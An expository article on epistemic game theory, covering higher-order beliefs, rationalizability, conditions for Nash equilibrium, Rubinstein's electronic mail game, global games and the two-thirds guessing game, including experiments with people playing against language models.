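# How beliefs about other agents change what a player can do in a game

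## Beliefs about other players and how they enter a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the outcome for each party depends on what the others choose. The parties, or players, may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. In its simplest form, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player by that player's own standard, so it may stand for money, years out of prison or somebody else's welfare. If the players choose without seeing each other's choices, the whole game can be written as a table.

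The table leaves out what the players think. Epistemic game theory adds a description of what each player knows and believes about the others and their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the field took shape in the 1980s in response to theorists who had been choosing among a game's possible solutions largely by intuition about rational play.

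### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who picks the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the row player believes that the column player will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p, which is higher by 1 for every value of p. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do. Defecting is therefore the best response to every belief in this game, and game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating.

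A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy is a player's full plan for the game, which is just one action if everyone moves once. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. A player who switched to cooperation alone would get −1 instead of 0. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, but it is not an equilibrium because a player who defected alone would get 3.

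So a player can be very wrong about the other and still pick the same action. But this conclusion depends on using the same p for both rows, which assumes that the row player's action doesn't affect the chance of the other cooperating.

### A coordination game and the chain it starts

Beliefs matter in a game without a dominant action. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide whether to act or stay put. If both act, each gets 1. A player who acts alone gets −2, and a player who stays put gets 0 whatever the other does.

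| | Bob acts | Bob stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann acts** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ann stays put** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Ann believes Bob will act with probability p, then acting is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 to her, which is at least zero only when p is at least 2/3. Both players acting and both staying put are equilibria, and Ann cannot tell from the table which of the two she is in.

Bob faces the same payoffs, so he too should act only if he gives Ann at least a 2/3 chance of acting. To predict what he will do, Ann therefore has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to act. Suppose she thinks Bob either is certain that she will act, in which case he acts, or gives her an even chance, in which case he stays put. If she gives the first possibility a 60% chance, acting is worth 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2 to her, so she stays put. If she gives it a 70% chance, acting is worth 0.1, so she acts. Her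 choice changes because her second-order belief, her belief about what Bob believes, is different, even though the payoffs are the same and Bob himself may be too.

The chain continues, because Bob may wonder what Ann thinks he thinks. In a three-part paper of 1967–68, John Harsanyi found a compact way to write down this regress. He gave each player a type, which includes everything private about the player that matters to the game: payoffs, information, and beliefs about the other players' types. In the example, Bob has two types, confident and doubtful, and Ann has one, which assigns 60% probability to Bob being confident and 40% to his being doubtful. To find out what Ann believes Bob believes, we look up the types she considers possible and read off their beliefs. Repeating this step gives each higher order of belief, so a few small tables replace an endless list.

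Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, use a version in which a player's type also fixes the player's action. They note that such a model does not prescribe what anyone should do. They compare it to a personal computer's operating system, since it only provides an orderly way to discuss what the players do, whether or not they are rational.

A fact is mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Ann and Bob have mutual knowledge of a letter's contents if each reads it in private, but they would normally have common knowledge of them if someone read it aloud with both in the room. Aumann and Brandenburger take "knowing" something to mean assigning it probability 1, which is slightly weaker than having no possibility of error.

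### What follows from rationality alone

Game theorists call a player rational if the player's action is a best response to the player's own beliefs, even if those beliefs are foolish. Suppose that the players are rational and that there is common belief in rationality, meaning that they all believe everyone is rational, all believe that everyone believes this, and so on. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed rationalizability as the solution concept for this case. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief consistent with common belief in rationality.

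One finds these actions by deletion. Bonanno (2012), in *Epistemic foundations of game theory*, works through a game in which Player 1 chooses a row and Player 2 a column. The table starts with the actions that will drop out first:

| | h | g | f | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 6, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **C** | 4, 0 | 6, 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 3 | 5, 4 |
| **A** | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |

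For Player 2, g is better than h in every row, so a rational Player 2 never picks h. Row D has one attraction for Player 1, the 6 against h. Once Player 1 is sure that Player 2 is rational, that attraction is gone, and C beats D in every column that remains. With D out of the way, f beats g for Player 2; with g out of the way, A beats C for Player 1. Rows A and B and columns e and f survive, and there the process stops. Each round of deletion uses up one more level of belief about the other's rationality. (Models of level-k reasoning let a player stop after a few levels.)

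Bonanno proves that the surviving combinations of actions are exactly the ones that common belief in rationality permits. He proves one direction by induction over the rounds of deletion. If nobody expects anybody to use an action deleted in an earlier round, then any action that would be deleted in the next round does worse than some alternative against everything the player considers possible, so a rational player does not take it. For the converse, he builds a model with one possible world for every surviving combination. In each world, a player is sure of their own action and considers every surviving action of the others possible. No action in the model is irrational, so rationality holds in every world and the players commonly believe it. If beliefs are probabilities, the deletion must also remove any action that a random mixture of other actions beats. With three or more players, this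 deletion matches common belief in rationality only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this procedure leaves only defection. In the game of Ann and Bob it deletes nothing at all. Ann may act because she is sure that Bob will, while Bob stays put because he is sure that she will. Both are rational, and each can believe the other rational all the way up, yet Ann loses 2. Common belief in rationality restricts beliefs to those that make sense of the other player, and it does nothing to make them correct. (Whether it settles play in games with several moves, where theorists reason backward from the last one, is a matter of dispute.)

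None of the four surviving combinations in Bonanno's game is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one a player has guessed wrong and would want to switch. In the combination of A and e, for example, Player 1 picks A because he correctly believes that Player 2 will pick e, but Player 2 picks e because she mistakenly believes that Player 1 will pick B. Her belief still makes sense, since B would be Player 1's best response if he expected f, and f would be Player 2's best response to A. The reasoning goes in a circle without reaching a contradiction.

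### When beliefs amount to an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger asked how little the players must know for an equilibrium to result. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then every action is a best response to the others' actual actions, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know the others' payoffs or think them rational. In one of their examples, the players in a coordination game reach an equilibrium in which they settle on the worse of two ways to match. Each is certain of the other's action, although the row player thinks there is an even chance that the column player is irrational.

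Players usually have only probabilities for what the others will do, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. They use conjectures to interpret mixed strategies, the randomized choices without which many games have no equilibrium. In their interpretation, each player picks a definite action without randomizing, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that action.

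Their theorem for two players is that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the two conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. If Ann gives positive probability to an action of Bob's, that action must be a best response to his conjecture about her, because she knows his payoffs, his conjecture and that he is rational. The same argument applies to Bob's conjecture about Ann. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which makes them an equilibrium.

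The circle of beliefs in Bonanno's game breaks once the players know each other's conjectures. If Player 2 knew that Player 1 expected e, Player 2 would see that Player 1 must pick A, and so could no longer expect B. If the payoffs are treated as numerical values (Bonanno's argument needs only their order), only one pair of conjectures can hold when each player knows the other's. Player 1 gives e a chance of 2/3 and f a chance of 1/3, and Player 2 gives A and B even chances. Each player is then indifferent between the two actions that the other thinks possible.

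With three or more players, the conditions are much stronger. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge and the players must share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that under these conditions everyone agrees about what each player may do, and the agreed conjectures form an equilibrium.

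The extra conditions, a common prior and common knowledge of conjectures, do more than make two players agree about a third, as a three-player game from Aumann and Brandenburger shows. Rowena and Colin each show one side of a coin. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins if they differ. Matt can take a safe payoff of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the two choices were independent, the coins would match half the time, so the bet would be worth 1.5 and Matt should take the safe 2. But Matt believes that the coins will match with probability 3/4. This belief is consistent with even odds on each coin, and it makes the bet worth 2.25, so he rationally bets. The agreed conjectures (even odds, even odds, Matt bets) are not an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger construct this situation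 once with a common prior but conjectures that are only mutual knowledge, and once with commonly known conjectures but no common prior, so neither condition can be dropped.

The conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary, since players can reach one by accident while knowing almost nothing. It is harder to explain how people who choose separately could come to know one another's conjectures, because the payoff table doesn't provide that knowledge. Tan and Werlang raised this worry in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as increasingly prevalent since. The usual reply is that history, evolution or culture can supply the knowledge, especially in coordination games. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want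 to make too much of it. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, say they are dissatisfied with such justifications of Nash equilibrium, partly because of the common prior. Their complaint seems fair for a single meeting between strangers.

### Three ways in which a belief can matter

A player still has to choose when equilibrium is not guaranteed. In a passage from *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker denies that games call for a special concept of rationality. He treats the acts of other agents, like natural disasters, as facts that a player is unsure of and can only hold more or less likely. The player uses other agents' payoffs, together with beliefs about how rational those agents are, only to predict what they will do. The player then maximizes expected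 payoff, as one would when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

On this view, the most common effect of a belief is to change how a player ranks the options. Ann's move from 60% to 70% does this without changing the options themselves. Doubts about rationality can also do this. In Bonanno's game, row D is useless against a rational opponent, but it is the best choice for a Player 1 who is convinced that Player 2 will mistakenly play h.

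A belief about another player can also open or close options because, unlike the weather, another player may respond to what it can see or predict. This makes it doubtful that a single p can cover both of Ann's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann believes that Bob can see her choice and will match it, she expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and domination no longer settles the matter. Similarly, a promise to cooperate only with those who cooperate gives a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate only if that opponent can learn of the promise and believes it. This fits Stalnaker's account, since how Bob would respond is one more fact to have beliefs about, but Ann now needs a separate belief for each thing she might do. Dekel and Gul warn against adopting those beliefs too readily. They argue that even if two players in the same position will end up doing the same thing, it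 does not follow that if one departed from the expected action, the other would too.

Both effects presuppose that the player has the relevant options in mind, but a belief can also change which strategies the player is aware of. Harsanyi recognized that players may not know which strategies are available to others or even to themselves, and he argued that all such gaps reduce to uncertainty about payoffs. This reduction works for a player who can assign a probability to a move being possible, but less well for one who has never thought of the move, and theorists have built separate models of unawareness for that case. A new theorem about an old game can make a player aware of a strategy without changing any payoffs, and a player who has read the theorem then has to consider whether the opponent has read it too.

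## The electronic mail game: many confirmations that never become common knowledge

Ann and Bob both gain if they act together, but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will act. In the 1970s, computer scientists found a limit to how far talking can help, in a puzzle called the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack and lose if only one does, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

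General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know that, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. He gets through again, but now B doesn't know that A has the acknowledgement, and A must acknowledge it in turn. No number of deliveries is enough, even if every message arrives. Suppose some plan works, and consider a working plan that needs the fewest deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack alone, the receiver must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and fewer deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of plan. Zero deliveries can't work either, because B would never have heard of the plan.

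Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge (B knows, A knows that B knows, and so on), but a guaranteed joint attack requires all the levels. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot create common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed.

Other tasks need only finitely many levels of knowledge. In the muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses also discuss, several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. If two are muddy, both answer no the first time. Each then realizes that the other must have seen mud too, and both answer yes the second time. With k muddy children, the muddy ones need k questions and k levels of knowledge to answer yes. When k is at least two, every child can already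 see that someone is muddy, but the father's public announcement supplies the missing level of knowledge. Telling each child the same thing in secret would not supply it.

### Rubinstein's game

Unlike the generals, most people will act without certainty. Ann, for example, will act if she gives Bob a 2/3 chance of acting. Even so, Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a few confirmations are not enough for her.

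Here is his game with Ann and Bob's payoffs in place of his own. The world is in a good state or a bad state with equal probability. In the good state, both players get 1 if they both act, and a player who acts alone gets −2. In the bad state, anyone who acts gets −2 whatever the other does. A player who stays put always gets 0. Only Ann learns the state. If it is good, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, which automatically confirms it, then hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with a small probability e, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses whether to act.

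| What happened | Ann's count | Bob's count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad state, no message | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Network lost the 1st message | 1 | 0 | e/2 |
| Network lost the 2nd message | 1 | 1 | e(1 − e)/2 |
| Network lost the 3rd message | 2 | 1 | e(1 − e)²/2 |
| Network lost the 4th message | 2 | 2 | e(1 − e)³/2 |

If e is 1%, the network delivers 99 messages on average before it loses one. Ann and Bob are then both certain that the state is good, certain that the other is certain, and so on through dozens of levels. If the good state were common knowledge, they could both act and get 1 each. In the electronic mail game, the only rationalizable action is to stay put, however many messages are delivered.

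The proof takes the rows of the table in order. Ann stays put at a count of 0 because she knows that the state is bad. When Bob's count is 0, either the state is bad or the network lost Ann's first message. The bad state has probability 1/(1 + e), which is more than one half, and Bob would lose 2 by acting in it. Even if Ann acted in the other case, Bob would lose on average by acting, so he stays put.

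If Ann's count is 1, either the network lost her message, which has probability e, or it delivered her message and lost Bob's confirmation, which has probability (1 − e)e. Given her count, the probability that her message was lost is e/(e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e). This is 50.25% when e is 1%, and it is always more than one half, because the confirmation can be lost only if her message arrived. If her message was lost, Bob's count is 0 and he stays put, as we just saw. Ann therefore believes the probability that Bob acts is less than one half. She needs it to be 2/3 to act herself, so she stays put.

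Bob at a count of 1 is in the same position. He sent a confirmation and heard nothing, so his own message is more likely to have been lost than Ann's reply to it, and if it was, Ann is at 1 and keeps to the safe action. The same reasoning applies to Ann at 2, to Bob at 2, and to every later count. By the fiftieth round both players are certain of the state, but a player still waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely than not that their last message was lost.

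The confirmations are what prevent Ann and Bob from coordinating. Suppose that Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's cannot answer. If Bob acts whenever the message reaches him, Ann's expected payoff from acting is (1 − e) − 2e = 1 − 3e, which is positive whenever the failure rate e is below 1/3. When Bob receives the message, he knows that the state is good and that Ann will act. So with a 1% failure rate, both can act after one message that cannot be answered, but not after a hundred successful messages in the game with confirmations, because there a missing confirmation gives a player reason to doubt that the other will act.

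Rubinstein's protocol is artificial, but Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. He says only that it "may" hold when players choose whether to communicate.

### How much common belief is enough

If knowledge to the fiftieth level doesn't help and one fairly reliable message does, the number of levels must be the wrong measure. Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a better one, common p-belief, in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This keeps all the levels of common knowledge but weakens the certainty required at each.

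Monderer and Samet showed that common p-belief can be checked with a single event instead of an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives probability at least p to its having happened. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has occurred and everyone gives the fact probability at least p whenever that event occurs. In the version with one message, the event is the message's arrival. When the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has and Ann gives its arrival a probability of 99%, so the good state is common 0.99-belief.

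For Ann and Bob, p = 2/3 is enough. Suppose some event is 2/3-evident and occurs only in the good state, and both players plan to act whenever they assign it probability at least 2/3. Whenever the event occurs, the state is good and both players act. A player who assigns the event at least 2/3 therefore assigns at least 2/3 to the state being good and the other acting, so acting is a best response.

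No such event exists in the electronic mail game. Any collection of rows from the table that leaves out the bad state has a topmost row. One of the two players cannot tell that row from the one just above it, which is outside the event and always more likely, so that player gives the event a probability of less than one half. The good state therefore never becomes even common 1/2-belief, however many confirmations arrive. Morris and Shin (1996) point out in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that perfect coordination needs common knowledge. Imperfect coordination is enough for Ann and Bob, but it still requires some bound on doubt that holds at every level.

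### Small errors about the payoffs

Doubt can also arise when each player observes the payoffs with a small private error, a case Carlsson and van Damme (1993) study in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In their best-known example, a player gets θ from acting together, θ − 1 from acting alone, and 0 from staying put. Ann and Bob's game is the case θ = 1/3 with every payoff multiplied by three, which doesn't change anyone's choices. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to act and also for both to stay put.

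Now suppose each player sees θ plus a small independent error, and θ can be below 0 or above 1. Acting is worth θ minus the probability that the other player stays put. A player whose reading is below 0 stays put whatever the other does. A player whose reading is just above 0 thinks the other's reading is about equally likely to be lower or higher. Since a player with a lower reading stays put, acting is worth at most about θ − 1/2, which is negative, so this player stays put too. This slightly raises the threshold below which players stay put, and the argument repeats until the threshold reaches 1/2. The same reasoning works downward from readings above 1, where acting is best whatever the other does, and shows that every player with a reading above 1/2 acts.

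As the error shrinks, each player's belief at any given level approaches what it would be if θ were commonly known, yet only one of the two equilibria remains. It is the risk-dominant one, which in a symmetric game like this means that each player takes the action that does best if the other is equally likely to choose either action. Ann and Bob should stay put, because under those odds acting has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

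Whether a small doubt gives this answer depends on the kind of doubt. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, discuss an example from Morris and Shin in which the players also see a public forecast of θ. Their private readings can be far more accurate than the forecast, but each player still relies on the forecast when choosing, because the other player has seen it too. As a result, everyone acts at θ = 1/3 if the forecast is high enough, and everyone stays put at θ = 2/3 if it is low enough.

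### Any rationalizable action can be made the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz generalize this from one game to all finite games. They prove that for any rationalizable action of a player in a finite model, and any number k, there is a player with almost the same beliefs up to order k for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if the new player's beliefs change slightly.

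They illustrate it with two electronic mail games. Each player gets 0.4 if both act, and a player who acts alone loses 0.6, so a player needs to be at least 60% sure that the other will act. The network loses half of all messages, and a sender who hears nothing back assigns probability 1/(2 − 1/2) = 2/3 to their own message having been lost. In the first game, acting is never worthwhile in the alternative state, and staying put spreads from a count of 0 to every higher count, as before. In the second game, acting is always worthwhile in the alternative state, so Bob acts at a count of 0. Ann, at a count of 1, then assigns probability at least 2/3 to Bob acting, which exceeds 60%, so she acts too, and the same reasoning extends to every higher count. A player with a count of 50 has identical beliefs in both games up to the fiftieth order, but must stay put in the first game and act in the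 second.

The general proof builds such chains to order. It assumes that for every action there is some possible payoff function under which that action is best whatever the others do, which Weinstein and Yildiz call the richness condition. Suppose that Ann's action is the one best response to some belief about the payoffs and Bob's choice. Replace each choice of Bob's in that belief by a type of Bob who is certain that the payoffs make this very choice dominant. Ann's beliefs about the payoffs are unchanged, but she now has only one view of what Bob will do, and only one best response to it. The next step puts this new Ann into the beliefs of a new Bob, and so on, so that each round pushes the alteration one order higher. (Where an action is merely tied for best, a slight shift in beliefs about payoffs breaks the tie first.)

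Theorists often narrow down a game's rationalizable outcomes with a refinement, a stricter solution concept such as "the players will choose the equilibrium they both prefer". Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's predictions are robust only if they hold for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the refinement added nothing. This is because an observer can learn only finitely many orders of the players' beliefs, and only imprecisely. For each rationalizable action, what the observer has learned is consistent with a situation in which that action is the only rationalizable one. Both actions are rationalizable in Ann and Bob's original game, so there is no robust prediction about who acts.

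One can object to this argument in two places. Penta (2013) objects to the richness condition because it drops every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs at once. He argues that this test is needlessly demanding in many settings. Two shopkeepers, for example, might doubt a good deal about each other without considering that the other would rather lose money. Penta's reply works for some games and fails for others. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz find a similar result for infinitely repeated games. Any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone are the only rationalizable ones for some slightly altered players. This holds even if the altered players take the payoff structure, and the rate at which players discount the future, to be common knowledge.

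The other disagreement is about what counts as a small change. Weinstein and Yildiz compare beliefs at the moment of choice and ignore how unlikely the players were to reach that moment. In their second game, the good state starts with only an even chance, and a network that loses half its messages will almost never deliver fifty in a row. Kajii and Morris (1997) also require the prior probabilities to be close. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, by this standard, a nearby game can still make staying put the only answer in this example, but no nearby game can make acting the only answer. The game with Ann and Bob's payoffs meets the stricter standard, because when e is 1%, a bad state with a prior chance of 1% is enough to start the chain.

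Weinstein and Yildiz defend their standard for cases where there is no real earlier stage and players start with their beliefs. That is reasonable for two strangers, but less so for a network engineer with years of records on lost packets. In both cases, the theorem limits what an observer can rule out, but it doesn't establish that people's choices depend on their fiftieth-order beliefs.

### What people do with public and private information

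In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) varied how people learned the payoffs of a risky joint venture. Some learned them privately, some from a messenger who told both partners, and some over a loudspeaker. More people tried to coordinate after the loudspeaker than in either other condition, as expected from the theory. The comparison between the loudspeaker and the messenger matters most, because both partners had the information in each case and the difference was how far each could count on the other having it.

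In one economics experiment, giving people common rather than private information changed their behaviour only slightly. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports on a game modelled on speculative attacks on a currency, in which an attack succeeds only if enough people join. In some sessions everyone saw the same information about the payoffs, and in others each person got a private signal. Global-games theory predicts a single threshold for joining when signals are private and several possible outcomes when information is common. In the experiment, people used thresholds in both conditions, and their thresholds moved with the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. Common information made them somewhat more willing to join, which brought them closer to the equilibrium that was best for all of them. But the point at which they coordinated was about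 as predictable with common information as with private.

Public information thus encouraged joint action in both experiments, though common knowledge did not make behaviour erratic, as multiple equilibria might lead one to expect. Neither experiment involved a long exchange of confirmations.

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) study how people get from a public event to endless levels of belief. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, both are watering a garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. When the crash was public, their certainty averaged 87.7% for the thought that it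 had happened, 76.2% for a thought with two levels of belief and 72.5% for one with six. The ratings for the deeper thoughts were far lower when only one character knew what the other knew.

De Freitas and colleagues also wrote a sentence with eighteen levels, which nobody could follow, and asked participants whether Edward would be justified in believing it. In the public stories, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% when knowledge was one-sided. A second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill. When the guards stood in full view of each other, 89.5% of 57 participants accepted the eighteen levels, compared with 17.5% when each guard saw the spill but not the other guard.

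These people evidently notice that an event is public and take the levels of belief for granted rather than working through them one by one, which is close to what Monderer and Samet do with an evident event. They also make mistakes that the induction in the electronic mail game does not allow for. Their confidence falls at deeper levels even where it shouldn't, and some people attribute endless levels of belief to the characters that the story doesn't support. Two of the three researchers, De Freitas and Pinker, made this second mistake themselves. They assumed that one-sided information justified two levels of belief, and designed their questions accordingly, until Huang spotted the error. The participants were judging fictional characters with nothing at stake, though, so the studies are evidence about how people attribute beliefs and only indirect evidence about what they would risk.

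If people do treat a few confirmations as enough, they may be better off. Suppose that Ann and Bob each act as soon as one message from the other has arrived, and e is 1%. In the good state, both act 98.01% of the time, and Bob acts alone in the 0.99% of cases where the network delivers Ann's message but loses his reply. On average Ann gets 0.98 and Bob 0.96, while players who carry the induction through get nothing. The rule is still not an equilibrium, because if Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he would do better not to act, so the rule lasts only as long as neither player examines that case too closely.

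Recent experiments on language models in coordination games vary a different belief, about who the other player is. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports about 53,000 games between copies of the same model. The copies tended to settle on the same obvious action, which helped when they had to match and often hurt when they had to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models were told they were playing with a copy or a person, and their written reasoning most often either mentioned that kind of partner or didn't mention who the partner was. Neither design separates facts that both players know from facts that are common knowledge between them. An experiment could test this difference by keeping the partner the same and varying only whether the players learned the payoffs privately, with some number of confirmations, or from an announcement that each could see the other receive.

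## Guessing two-thirds of the average against people, machines and copies

In the electronic mail game, doubt spreads from the lowest count to the highest, and each step takes one more level of belief about the other player. The guessing game has a similar chain of reasoning, but each player's answer roughly shows how far they followed it. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

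Economists also call this game the beauty contest. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The winner was the reader whose choice came nearest to the average. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes the passage, in which investors end up "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

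### From 50 down to 0

The average cannot be above 100, so the winning number cannot be above 66.7. A higher guess never does better than 66.7 and sometimes does worse, so a careful player rules it out. If everyone does this, the winning number is at most 44.4, and if everyone also rules out guesses above 44.4, it is at most 29.6. These rounds of deletion work like the ones that find rationalizable actions. When players must choose whole numbers, only 0 remains after 11 rounds, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025).

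If players may guess fractions, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. They then share the prize, and a player who alone guessed higher would be further from the target than the rest. If everyone guessed the same number above 0, one player could win outright by guessing slightly lower.

Most people don't get that far. Level-k reasoning models where they stop. It starts from an imaginary level-0 player who guesses at random and so averages 50. A level-1 player thinks everybody else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player thinks everybody else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. (These numbers ignore the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is small in a large group.) Every player above level 0 is rational but holds the odd belief that all the others stopped exactly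 one step earlier.

*A cognitive hierarchy model of games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) gives players the more plausible belief that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in the proportions of a Poisson distribution. If people take 1.5 steps on average, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, expects an average of 40, and guesses 26.7. The table compares the two models with the deletion argument.

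| Steps of reasoning | Highest number left after deletion | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Without end | 0 | 0 | 22.3 |

The last column levels off at 22.3 because that is two-thirds of the average guess in such a population. In the cognitive hierarchy, a player who thinks harder predicts the others more accurately and has no reason to lower their guess all the way to 0.

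### Why 0 usually loses

Rosemarie Nagel published the classic experiment on the two-thirds game in 1995. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) gives her participants' average guess as 36.73, which makes the winning number 24.5. A guess of 0 loses to any guess from 1 to 48. The level 2 guess misses the winning number by 2.3, the level 1 guess by 8.8 and the level 3 guess by 9.7. The best plan against these people was to think about one step further than most of them did. Guessing 0 makes sense only for a player who expects nearly everyone else to guess close to 0.

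We can't tell from a guess of 33 whether the person was unable to reason further or had worked out the whole chain and doubted that anyone else would. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015), Terri Kneeland measured levels of reasoning more directly, using games arranged in a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, except that one player has a dominant action, which is best whatever anyone else does. Her subjects played every position in two rings that differed only in that one player's payoffs. If someone two places away changes their choice between the rings, they must be reasoning about what the player in between will believe. Nearly all of her subjects took the dominant action when they had one, and most counted on a neighbour to take it. Fewer than half went one level further, and fewer still went beyond that.

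People also adjust their guesses to their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. Changing the label was enough to change their guesses because it changed what they expected of their opponents.

### People facing language models

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the two-thirds game for a £3 prize, which tied winners split. The students played first against two other participants and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23. Half of them lowered their number, by 18.2 on average, and 37.7% raised it, by 7.3 on average. The share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3% (from 3 people to 11). Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, so much of the shift came from a few people who moved to the equilibrium guess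 of 0.

Some of this difference may come from practice, since everyone played against people first. In three of the four sessions, the students had already played several versions of the game before the relevant round against people. In those sessions, the averages differed by only 4.1 points and the difference was no longer statistically significant, though students still guessed zero about three times as often against the models.

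Barak and Costa-Gomes used a two-player version of the game to find the strong reasoners. With two players, the lower number always wins. If one player says 0 and the other 50, for example, the target is 16.7, and 0 is closer. Guessing 0 can never lose, and a player can work this out without predicting the opponent's guess. Barak and Costa-Gomes counted a student as a strong reasoner if the student guessed 0 in at least one two-player game and passed two checks on responding to known and predicted choices. They report that 35.7% of strong reasoners guessed 0 against the language models, compared with 10% of the other students. This is suggestive at best, because the difference was not significant at the 5% level and the paper is inconsistent about whether there were 12 or 17 strong reasoners.

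Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six trusted the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected them to cooperate by choosing 0 so that all three players would share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. Cooperation is a strange reason to choose 0, because the prize is fixed and the players would also share it if they all chose 25.

The students were all wrong about how the models would play. When Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. The students who guessed 0 still won, because the average of 0, 50 and 50 is 33.3, which makes the target 22.2, and 0 is closer to that than 50 is. Any number below 50 would have won. In a group of three, a player's own number has a large effect on the average, so 0 wins whenever the lower of the two opponents' numbers is more than four-fifths of the higher. The students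 therefore had little to lose from their mistaken belief and little chance to learn from it.

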